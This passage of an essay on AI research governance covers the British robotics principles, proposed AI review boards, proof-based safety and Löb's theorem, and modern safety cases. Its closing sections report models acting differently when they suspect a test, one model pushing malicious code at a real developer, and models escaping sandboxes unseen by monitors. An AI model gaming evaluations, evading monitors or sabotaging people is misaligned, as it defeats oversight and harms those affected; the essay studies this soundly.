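Most of the five British rules concern robots intended for sale or use, but the group addressed researchers more directly in seven "high-level messages" that accompanied the rules. The second was that "bad practice hurts us all". Boden and colleagues feared that a few irresponsible roboticists could cost the whole field its credibility in the press, as they thought had happened to scientists working on genetically modified crops. They concluded that researchers had a duty to take responsibility for the field's public image, and they promised to contact journalists who published errors. This protects the public when it leads researchers to behave better, but researchers worried about the field's image may also prefer to play down real dangers.

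Another message was that researchers should work with experts in social science, law, philosophy and the arts to understand the consequences of their research. The group had done this itself, unlike the AAAI panel, which recommended such collaboration but consisted almost entirely of AI researchers.

The sixth message was about whether there should be limits on what researchers make openly available. The participants strongly supported open-source software, but they wondered what would happen if "script kiddies", inexperienced hackers who use other people's programs, got hold of software that could control a robot. They gave no answer and said they needed help thinking about it. This message was the closest to the worries about AGI, because it concerned harm that might follow from publishing research even if the researchers had not been careless.

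### The weapons exception and the lack of enforcement

The national-security exception drew criticism as soon as the principles came out. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who had helped write them, published a blog post called *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011), and a reader objected in the comments that "national security" could mean anything. Winfield replied that the phrase was the part he was least happy with. He said that armed forces were already using armed robots, and that the group hoped the exception would persuade military roboticists to accept the other principles. Bryson recalled that most of those present had pacifist sympathies but expected to have less influence if they opened with a rule that everyone knew to be false.

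The exception leaves a narrower rule against weapons in civilian life. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (Müller, 2017), the philosopher Vincent Müller argued that even this narrower rule essentially restates European law, which already reserves weapons of war for the state. Bryson thought it added more than that, because it ruled out police robots that kill. In her view police may kill only in self-defense, and a robot has no self to defend. But the group did not mention the police in the rule, and a government could easily describe an armed police operation against terrorists as a matter of national security.

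Nobody was responsible for enforcing the principles. Boden and colleagues said they intended the rules mainly to inform debate, not as "hard-and-fast laws". They created no committee to check compliance and no penalty for violations. EPSRC and AHRC funded research, as NIH did in biology, but the group did not ask them to make grants conditional on following the principles. Bryson wanted the principles to become firmer policy or even law, but in 2016 she did not yet know how to achieve that.

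### The critics of 2016 and 2017

In April 2016 the main British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to reconsider the principles. Contributors submitted fourteen papers, and participants voted on fourteen possible changes or additions. Prescott and Szollosy reported that nine passed, although their breakdown of the votes shows only seven with a majority. Everyone agreed that the principles needed amendment "through a thorough and inclusive process". Boden and colleagues formally published the principles the next year with the rules and messages unchanged.

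Müller mainly complained that the group had confused legal obligations with ethical demands. Readers might think the second rule was optional, even though breaking the law can lead to punishment. The phrase "as far as is practicable" made this worse, since people normally have to obey the law whether it is practicable or not. He also noted that a robot nobody sells is not legally a product. This is a serious gap for research, because product-safety law may not cover an experimental machine that never leaves the laboratory. Müller wanted the group to set out what the law already required and then say what more they were asking for.

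In a commentary, Paula Boddington argued that a robot's safety depends on what it is doing and where. A machine can meet its specification and still be dangerous in some settings, so she suggested that the principles might need to separate the ethics of design from the ethics of use.

Tony Prescott, who chaired the workshop, objected to the claim that robots are "just tools". In *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017), he separated what robots are from how people see them. The principles are based on the assumptions that robots are tools and that people will see them as tools unless a designer misleads them. But people may become attached to a machine even when they know what it is. In a 1944 experiment, viewers of a film described its simple moving geometric shapes as if they were people. Making it obvious that a robot is a machine might therefore do little to prevent attachment. A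 robot might also have real psychological abilities that people overlook because they are sure it is only a tool.

Prescott thought the same certainty might keep researchers from noticing the early signs of a self-improving AI. This concern belongs to the argument about AGI, which the group had left out. A rule that humans are always responsible helps a court assign blame after an accident, but it doesn't ensure that those humans can still control the machine. Bryson answered that the principles were meant to integrate existing kinds of robots into existing law, not to settle what might be possible. She added that if AI did change what it means to be a machine, telling users about the change would still satisfy the fourth rule. Her defense works for the robots of 2010, but it also means that the principles gave little guidance to anyone trying to build something much more capable.

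### From principles to a British Standard

The principles had their clearest practical effect on BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots that BSI, the British standards body, published in April 2016. Bryson (2016) wrote that the principles had "heavily influenced" the standard, and Boden and colleagues wrote that it incorporates them. The standard lists deception, whether intentional or not, and anthropomorphism among its ethical hazards. Winfield sat on the working group that wrote it, and Bryson attended two or three meetings as an observer. These accounts come from people with an interest in the principles' success, but the overlap in membership and content makes the influence credible.

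In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles on AI. Bryson considers them essentially the British principles, with one about human wellbeing in place of the one about weapons. The two sets are similar, but she does not describe how one led to the other, and by 2019 many organisations had published lists that included safety, transparency and accountability.

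BS 8611 turns the general principles into a procedure. Its users identify a robot's ethical hazards, assess the risks and then try to remove or reduce them. According to BSI (2023), which describes the current edition, these hazards include psychological and social harm as well as physical injury, and the guidance covers a robot's whole life. Its intended readers include designers, managers, operators and the engineers who put systems together. The standard gives manufacturers much more detailed guidance than five short rules, but it is still only guidance. Because it is about robots, a team developing an AGI purely in software would have had little reason to consult it.

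## How would an AI research review board have worked?

The AAAI panel and the British roboticists left researchers to decide whether a project should go ahead, but Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a committee to decide. Their 2012 paper describes these AI research review boards in a single paragraph and compares them to the boards that review medical research. The paragraph outlines a procedure but leaves most of the details open.

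### The proposal

As in medicine, a research team would presumably submit a proposal before starting work. The board was to evaluate "each research proposal", so both a team improving a spellchecker and a team trying to build an AGI would have to apply. In his 2011 version, Yampolskiy asked only that the board's members be experts in AI. A year later, he and Fox added that these experts should have training in the new ethical questions that advanced AI raises.

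The board would then decide whether each project was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects would go ahead, while the others would face restrictions ranging from supervision to funding limits to a partial or complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox gave no examples of these restrictions. Supervision might mean that an outside expert reads the team's results every month, and a partial ban might let a team study planning but forbid it to build a program that rewrites its own code.

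The proposal made an exception for research on making AGI safe, which the board should encourage unless the risks were out of proportion to the likely benefits. This exception makes the board's job harder, because a team that wants to know whether a self-improving program keeps its original goals may have to build one, which is the kind of project the board exists to stop. The board would have to weigh the danger of the experiment against the value of the answer. To encourage safety research, it would also need incentives such as grants, in addition to the power to approve or refuse proposals.

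Yampolskiy and Fox also described a second kind of expert review, for use after somebody had built a powerful AI and confined it. Safety engineers who knew the AI's design and the details of its confinement would check each question before anyone put it to the AI. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that artimetrics, a young field concerned with identifying and authenticating software agents, might be useful training for these reviewers, because its practitioners already had to recognize disguised programs. Like confinement itself, this review could fail if the AI were smarter than its reviewers. The research review board would have an advantage because it would do its work before the AI existed, when only the applicants might try to deceive it.

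### What the proposal left open

HHS settled many of the missing details long ago for medical and social research. The table compares the two arrangements, using the Common Rule as it stood in June 2026.

| Question | AI research review board | IRB under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What test does a project have to pass? | It must be narrow AI. There are no criteria for telling. | A list of conditions, including low and reasonable risks to subjects |
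| Who runs the board? | No answer | The research institution, or another organisation by written agreement |
| What can a refused applicant do? | No answer | Read the board's reasons and respond. The institution cannot overrule a refusal. |
| Which research does it cover? | "Each research proposal", with no mention of companies | Research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates |
| What if the project changes? | No answer | The researcher reports the change and normally waits for approval |

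A government could fill some of these gaps by copying the right-hand column. Appeals would need more thought, because the Common Rule sets up no higher body to hear them. That may be tolerable when a researcher loses one study, but a complete ban on a line of AI research could end a career or close a company.

The choice of members would probably have mattered more than any rule of procedure. A board of people like the skeptics on the AAAI panel might have approved almost everything. A board that Yampolskiy and Fox picked would have been much stricter, and both boards would have met the requirement that members be experts in AI.

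The largest gap was that a board with the same reach as an IRB would have had no authority over companies that paid for their own research. The legal scholar Richard Posner had suggested a stronger, federal board with the legal power to forbid dangerous projects, but Yampolskiy and Fox did not say whether they wanted their boards to have such powers.

### A screening example

Some rough arithmetic with illustrative figures shows how such a board might perform. Suppose that researchers submit 10,000 proposals a year and that 10 of them really lead towards AGI. Suppose also that the board is good at its job, catching 9 of those 10 and wrongly flagging only 5% of the other 9,990.

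Five percent of 9,990 is about 500, so the board flags about 509 projects. Nine of these, less than 2%, are dangerous, and one other dangerous project gets through.

The flags are still informative, because a flagged proposal has about a 1 in 57 chance of leading towards AGI, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a proposal picked at random. But dangerous projects are so rare that even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If the board cut that error rate to 1%, about 100 of the 109 projects it flagged would still be harmless.

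How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged project. Supervising 509 projects to watch the 9 dangerous ones would be a nuisance, but banning them all would stop about 500 harmless projects every year. It would make sense to begin with supervision and have a second panel examine the flagged projects more closely. If that panel were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 33 projects on the list, of which 8 would be dangerous. It would also clear one dangerous project that the first panel had caught, so about two in ten dangerous projects would now go undetected. In practice, the panels would probably make some of the same mistakes, because their members would share ideas about what AGI research looks like.

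A dangerous project that gets past review is a worse problem for an AI board than for an IRB. An IRB that wrongly approves a study endangers its participants. If one badly designed AGI would kill everyone, as Yampolskiy and Fox believed, a board that misses one such project a year can only delay that outcome.

A review board might delay AGI considerably. A project can lead towards AGI without producing one, and the team may have to return to the board for the next stage. If reaching AGI took three dangerous projects in a row, and the board had an independent 90% chance of catching each, it would have a one in a thousand chance of missing all three. This assumes that applicants are honest. A team that wanted to build an AGI could describe its work as a better spellchecker, and the board would have only the written proposal to judge by.

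### Is medical review the right model?

IRBs were a poor model for a board whose main concern was the public, because the Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), excludes from their review the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. HHS kept this exclusion when it revised the rule in 2017.

The exclusion covers only harm that comes from using a study's results, such as another team reading a paper and building a dangerous machine. If an AI escaped from its makers during an experiment, the harm would come from the research itself. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on human research, drew a similar line in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It argued that IRBs should consider direct risks to people outside a study when those risks exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. For example, a patient in a gene-therapy trial might pass the virus used in the treatment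 to a relative. There was a precedent in the Tuskegee study, where the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the study.

SACHRP suggested that boards consider how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly it follows from the research. It gave the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. An IRB should consider that the study might stigmatize their families, but not that politicians might read the results and send such boys to boot camps, because that would depend on too many other decisions.

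An escaped AGI would do very serious harm as a direct result of the experiment. But SACHRP also said that a harm that has never happened before is not ordinarily foreseeable, so an IRB could have dismissed the danger. An IRB would also have reviewed the proposal only if the project had human subjects.

Ethics committees elsewhere consider possible disasters. SACHRP quoted Australia's national rules on transplanting animal tissue into people, under which committees should consider unknown risks to the public and "the potential for catastrophic harm" if an animal disease spread to humans. An AI board could have had similar rules. But it could not have relied on consent, as medical review does when patients agree to the risks of a trial, because nobody could ask everyone on Earth to agree to the risks of an AGI.

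Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are a better fit, because they already deal with things that might escape and harm the public. Jordan, who drew up a detailed plan for AI review committees in 2019, thought IBCs might be the best model. She pointed out that they work in the area of research with the most scientific uncertainty. Until April 2019, they could also refer difficult cases to a 15-member national committee, which held public hearings.

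Some IBCs also reviewed research that other people might misuse. A 2012 federal policy covered biological research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health or national security. Under the Common Rule, IRBs are supposed to ignore similar harms. The policy listed experiments of concern, such as making a disease agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. An AI board could have used a list like this instead of the question about AGI. It might have asked whether a program would rewrite its own learning method, copy itself to other computers, or run without anyone able to stop it. These questions would have been easier to answer than whether a project would one day lead to AGI.

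But biologists know much more about their hazards than anyone knew about AGI in 2012, when there was no AGI to study. An IBC can ask how infectious a microbe is, how it spreads, how long it survives outside the body and whether there is a vaccine. Biologists also relaxed their rules as experience showed that recombinant DNA was less dangerous than they had feared. If Yampolskiy and Fox were right, people could not learn about superintelligence in the same way, because they might not survive the first serious accident.

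### Where does narrow AI end?

The board's decisions would all depend on telling narrow AI from work that might lead to AGI. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argued that nobody could do this clearly enough for government policy. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, thought the two differed conceptually but knew of no rigorous test to distinguish them. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests and reached no definite conclusion. The experts recommended combining the results of many evaluations into an overall judgment. An earlier workshop, funded by the US Navy's research office, had achieved even less.

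OpenCog was hard to classify because its developers were aiming at AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and the developers had built some of them largely for that purpose. Goertzel and Pitt asked how intelligent a call-center chatbot, a house-cleaning robot or a search engine that understood ordinary language would have to be before a government banned it. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such a limit. A programmer at a hedge fund could replace an approved statistical formula with more powerful machine-learning code, and it was hard to see who would stop them.

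Goertzel and Pitt had an interest in the answer, since a strict board would have restricted their own project. They were also arguing against government bans, which need a sharper definition than supervision does. But Yampolskiy later accepted much of their point. He and Sotala, who favored regulation, said that they divided AI into narrow AI and AGI only for simplicity and that there was no clear way to define dangerous AGI.

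In 2013 a reader on an online forum asked Yampolskiy where he would draw the line between narrow AI and AGI. He replied that a system is narrow if nobody can move it to a different field without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not learn to sort mail, and Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, could not drive a car. An ordinary person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after some teaching, and an AGI could change jobs in the same way.

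This is a reasonable test for a finished machine, but the board would have to apply it to a plan for one. The test also does not clearly classify a system that is flexible within limits, such as a program that could learn any office task from a few examples but could not drive.

A board could have managed without an exact definition of AGI, just as IRBs decide whether risks are reasonable without a formula. Many cases in 2012 would have been easy, because spellcheckers were plainly narrow and a few groups openly said they were trying to build AGI. The board could have supervised the projects that were harder to classify.

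However, boards that rely on judgment tend to disagree. Jordan noted that vague standards of risk lead IRBs to make very different demands of researchers. If AI boards differed as much, a team that expected a refusal could look for an institution with a more lenient board. Goertzel and Pitt therefore had a strong case against a ban that depended on the word "AGI", but a weaker one against expert review with mild restrictions.

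### Power, timing and cost

Readers of the same forum raised more practical objections in 2012 and 2013. One asked who would run the boards and who would ensure that people with so much power could be trusted. This reader also feared that restrictions would let less careful researchers reach AGI first. That objection led others to prefer funding safety research.

Yampolskiy and Fox did not address the danger that a board might abuse its power. The Common Rule's requirements on conflicts of interest and outside members offer some protection. An AI board would need such rules even more, because Yampolskiy and Fox wanted only AI experts on it. The people best able to judge a proposal might be the applicant's friends or competitors, and competitors would get an early look at the applicant's plans. Sotala and Yampolskiy also expected lobbying from groups that would profit from faster progress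 towards AGI and from groups that would profit from delay, so a board could become too lenient as easily as too harsh.

Another reader asked whether boards were needed yet, since it was hard to imagine an AGI within five years. Yampolskiy answered that somebody might propose a workable design in four years, and that it would be too late to act once everyone saw how to build one. He was right that review takes a long time to set up, as 25 years passed in medicine between Beecher's article and the Common Rule. But an early board has few dangerous projects to find. If only one of the 10,000 proposals in the screening example led towards AGI, the board would still flag about 500 harmless ones.

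The reader also suggested that the proposal amounted to giving up AGI. Yampolskiy had told MIRI that giving it up was not desirable. He now said that giving it up or delaying it would be desirable, but that he did not think anyone could do it. He also said that society could get most of the benefits of AI from specialized systems. If so, society would lose few of those benefits when the board stopped a real AGI project, but the projects it flagged by mistake would be the specialized ones that Yampolskiy expected to provide most of them.

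The history of IRBs suggests how a review system can grow. Jordan called them the "most maligned" of the research committees. SACHRP described complaints of "mission creep", in which boards take on financial conflicts of interest, medical privacy and ethics training beyond their original work. HHS has since removed some of the burden. The revised Common Rule no longer requires yearly review of most low-risk studies, and it exempts many brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults, such as solving puzzles or playing an online game. American institutions that work together on a study must now generally share one board.

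These changes suggest that some of the old requirements did little to protect anyone. They also show that a government can trim a review system without abolishing it. An AI board could have started with broad exemptions for work like spellchecking and mail sorting, and well-chosen exemptions would have reduced false alarms.

AI review boards would have been hard to staff. According to Jordan, there were 11,913 registered IRBs in September 2019. Even a tenth as many AI boards, with five members each, would have needed about 6,000 experts, and few people in 2012 had studied the ethics of advanced AI. A small number of national boards would have needed far fewer experts, but they would have known less about the laboratories they reviewed.

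The boards would also have needed researchers' goodwill. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation may fail if researchers think the danger is overblown and obey only the letter of the rules. Most AI researchers in 2012 probably did think it was overblown, judging by the AAAI panel. Yampolskiy and Fox would have had to persuade much of their field to take the danger seriously before researchers accepted a board's decisions as willingly as biologists had accepted their moratorium.

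### Would the board have caught large language models?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can do many kinds of tasks. They are a good test of the proposal because they are far more general than any AI from 2012, and much of the early research behind them looked narrow.

In 2017, four years after Yampolskiy's remark about a workable design, a team at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's large language models. The researchers presented it mainly as a better way to translate. They tested it from English into German and French, and also showed that it could learn to analyze the grammar of English sentences. A board would almost certainly have classed a proposal about machine translation as narrow AI. The result of Yampolskiy's own test is unclear, because the design adapted easily from translation to grammar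 but each trained system did only one job.

The answer was much clearer by 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The model could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without being redesigned for each task. OpenAI had stated in its 2018 charter that it would try to build AGI, so a board that asked applicants about their aims would have flagged the company's work from then on. The board would still have approved the Google project, which supplied GPT-3's basic design and was public by then.

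Yampolskiy and Fox wanted the board to flag any project that "may potentially lead" to AGI. If the board had interpreted this broadly, it would have flagged the transformer and most other neural network research, but under a narrow interpretation it would have approved nearly every step until general models already existed. In the screening example, each proposal is either dangerous or harmless, which makes the board's task look easier than it would have been. The research behind language models was spread over many projects, few of which would have looked dangerous when proposed.

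A rule requiring review of changes to approved research might have worked better than a test of subject matter. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, but it was more than a hundred times larger. Under the Common Rule, a researcher who wants to change an approved study must normally go back to the IRB first. If an AI board had treated a large increase in size as such a change, it would have reviewed GPT-3 before training began, even if it had approved GPT-2 as narrow AI. The board would have needed authority over companies, because Google and OpenAI did this work outside the federal funding system that gives IRBs most of their power.

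## What proof of safety was to come before further research?

A review board could only stop a dangerous project or slow it down. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a safe design, preferably one its makers could mathematically prove safe, before anyone tried to build an AGI. They proposed AI safety engineering, a science of building AI that is safe and stays safe. Its "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. The challenge was unmet in 2012 and remains so.

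Yampolskiy and Fox were concerned with the point at which an AI becomes as good as a human engineer at designing the next AI. They expected a superintelligence to get around any restraint, so its goals would have to be safe from the start and stay safe. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it was safe and that its next upgrade would be too.

Version 1 of an AI might design version 2 and hand over the code with a proof that version 2 keeps the safe goal. People would check the proof, probably with a simple program that reads it line by line, and would switch on version 2 only if every step was valid. Version 2 would then do the same for version 3. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could in principle check the work of a machine far cleverer than they are.

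Yampolskiy and Fox thought it would be catastrophic if a safe machine designed an unsafe upgrade, because the new machine would be more capable as well as more dangerous. They warned that a single bug would void the guarantee of safety, and that a hardware fault or a short circuit could introduce one years after the original design. But they also expected the AI itself to be a powerful help to engineers, because it would try to protect its goals from change.

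### A thousand upgrades

If each upgrade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the safe goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 upgrades is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After 5,000 upgrades it is below 1%. For the goal to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, the risk per upgrade must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

Testing could hardly establish that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. For 95% confidence, engineers would need to see about 300,000 upgrades in a row without a failure. They would also need a way to survive any failure that occurred during testing. A valid proof would cover every case at once, so it appealed to people who expected thousands of upgrades.

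The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. If each generation were twice as good as the last at avoiding mistakes, the total risk over any number of upgrades would be about 1 in 500, and most of it would come from the first few, which people could inspect closely. Yampolskiy and Fox expected the opposite trend, because they thought errors grow at least in proportion to a system's complexity, and perhaps exponentially. The calculation also assumes that a lost goal can't be recovered. If people noticed the problem while they could still switch the machine off, they could go back to the previous version.

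### Löb's theorem

Yampolskiy and Fox also saw a mathematical reason why an AI might be unable to supply the proofs. A formal system is a fixed set of assumptions and rules of inference, and it is sound if everything provable in it is true. An AI that could prove its own system sound could trust any successor that used the same system, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is an obstacle to such a proof.

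*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives Löb's theorem for systems at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves the statement "if there is a proof of X in this system, then X is true", it also proves X. The system therefore cannot show that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy unless it can already prove the statement.

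An AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic but finds proofs faster. The AI cannot list everything its successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. For each action, that guarantee has the form Prov(X) → X, where X is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, an AI that could prove the guarantee for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including flooding a city. A sound logic cannot prove false statements, so the AI cannot prove the guarantee it needs.

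The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that amounts to "if there is a proof of L, then X is true". Suppose the system proves Prov(X) → X. If there is also a proof of L, the system can prove that L has a proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. By the supposition, X is then true. So if there is a proof of L, then X is true, which is L itself. The system has therefore proved L, and X follows.

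The AI may be right to trust its successor even if it cannot prove that the successor is safe. It could use a stronger logic than its successor, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But the successor would then need an even weaker logic for its own successor, and after enough upgrades the logic may be too weak to be useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two restrictions that avoid the problem. Engineers could forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems, or they could stop the AI from rewriting certain parts of its own code.

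### What later work achieved

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up the problem in 2013. They wanted agents that "tile". The entry *tiling agents* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explains that such agents create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent could justify switching on the next, and no agent's logic fell below a chosen strength.

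In 2014 MIRI reported that its simplified models of self-modifying AI still ran into Löb's theorem and a "procrastination paradox". In the paradox, an agent that must press a button at some point may put it off because it can prove that its successor will press it. If every successor reasons the same way, the button is never pressed. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the wider problem, which they called Vingean reflection. An agent has to reason reliably about future versions of itself, even though they may be much more intelligent and it therefore cannot predict exactly what they will do.

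The more promising route was to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reported that a theory by Scott Garrabrant avoided obstacles of this kind for agents reasoning about improved versions of themselves. The theory covers uncertainty about mathematics, such as how to bet on the 50th digit of pi before calculating it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some basic results on when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

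*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about its own reasoning. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

So Löb's theorem is less of a barrier than it seemed in 2012, at least for idealized agents. But this progress helps little with the models that companies build today, which are neural networks and don't choose their actions by proving theorems. To prove one safe, someone would first have to describe mathematically what its billions of learned numbers do and what safe behavior is.

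### Was the challenge solvable?

Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that Hugo de Garis, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel doubted that the safety challenge had a solution, or that anyone could prove a solution correct. Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Goertzel, who was building an AGI himself, both took the prospect of advanced AI seriously.

They found this fairly plausible. A practical intelligence probably needs many specialized parts, since general methods have too many possibilities to search through, and a system with many parts has more places where errors can go unnoticed. Self-improvement adds to the difficulty, because the system must reason about itself and the decision theories of the time often failed at that. Yampolskiy soon shared these doubts. In his interview with MIRI, he added that a safe AGI would probably be harder to build than an unsafe one, and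 that nobody could test it in small steps.

If they were right, a rule requiring proof of safety before AGI research could continue would have amounted to a permanent ban. Yampolskiy and Fox did not quite require this, since they treated proof as the ideal, but they never said how much less would be enough. Confinement could not replace proof, because its own proponents called it a temporary measure.

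In 2014, MIRI's researchers took a more modest view of proof. They still wanted to use mathematics, but they described formal proofs about AGI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence", because any proof depends on assumptions that may be wrong. On this view, proofs and tests are both evidence of differing strength, and the practical question is how much evidence a developer needs before going ahead.

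### From proof to evidence

Companies have since come to rely mainly on evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and measure what it can do or tends to do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first company policies on evaluating models for severe risks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. An evaluation only produces a score, so someone still has to argue that the score means the model is safe enough.

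Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. For a chatbot, the objective might be that it gives no significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The argument might be that it lacks the necessary knowledge, and the evidence would be its poor results on tests of that knowledge. The scope might cover the chatbot as its developer sells it but exclude versions that customers have retrained.

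This argument fails once a model has the knowledge. The developer must then argue either that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second claim is close to what Yampolskiy and Fox wanted someone to prove, and it is the hardest to support with test results.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior.) Like Yampolskiy and Fox, OpenAI wanted safety to come first, but it asked for much less than proof. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier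 AI risk* reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases, which it uses alongside several layers of protection, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when its own staff use a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a detailed example of such an argument. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intended. Anthropic supported the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misaligned models, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Each kind of evidence alone supported a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

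Combining several weak arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they can fail independently, but the combination is much weaker than it looks if the same mistake affects them all. For example, a model that hides its aims well could mislead people about earlier models and the current one in the same way. Anthropic listed this sort of problem among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, which makes it harder to argue from one generation of models to the next.

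The company also had Claude, its own AI, review the assessment. Yampolskiy and Fox would have let a machine argue for its own safety too, but they wanted a proof, which people could check without trusting the machine. Evaluating a probabilistic argument requires judgment, and a misaligned reviewer could judge it dishonestly.

### Models that suspect a test

In 2014 MIRI had already described how a safety inspection might fail. An AGI might work out that passing would serve its goals, and so act in ways that made it look safer than it was. Models now often notice that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs.

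A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better because of it. The difference matters because passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model would hide its behavior when it recognized the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and has a test that would reveal the tendency 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. If a dangerous model would recognize the test half the time and hide the tendency whenever it did, a pass would lower the chance only to about 6%. If it would always recognize the test and hide the tendency, a pass would leave the chance at 10%.

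Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and the researcher called the work "very tentative".

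Anthropic's investigators also used tools that read a model's internal states to look for awareness of being tested, and an automated judge then scored how far that awareness had shaped a choice. It had shaped choices in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from one set of behavioral tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company did not estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

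In July 2026, during a security test at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

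Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

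A developer can also read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this evidence is getting weaker too. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. The institute also asked models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest of these environments, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

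In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when a harmful act is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning.

Timing is another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could have tried to corrupt its successor. Yampolskiy and Fox had worried about this step from one generation to the next. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

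### Formal guarantees today

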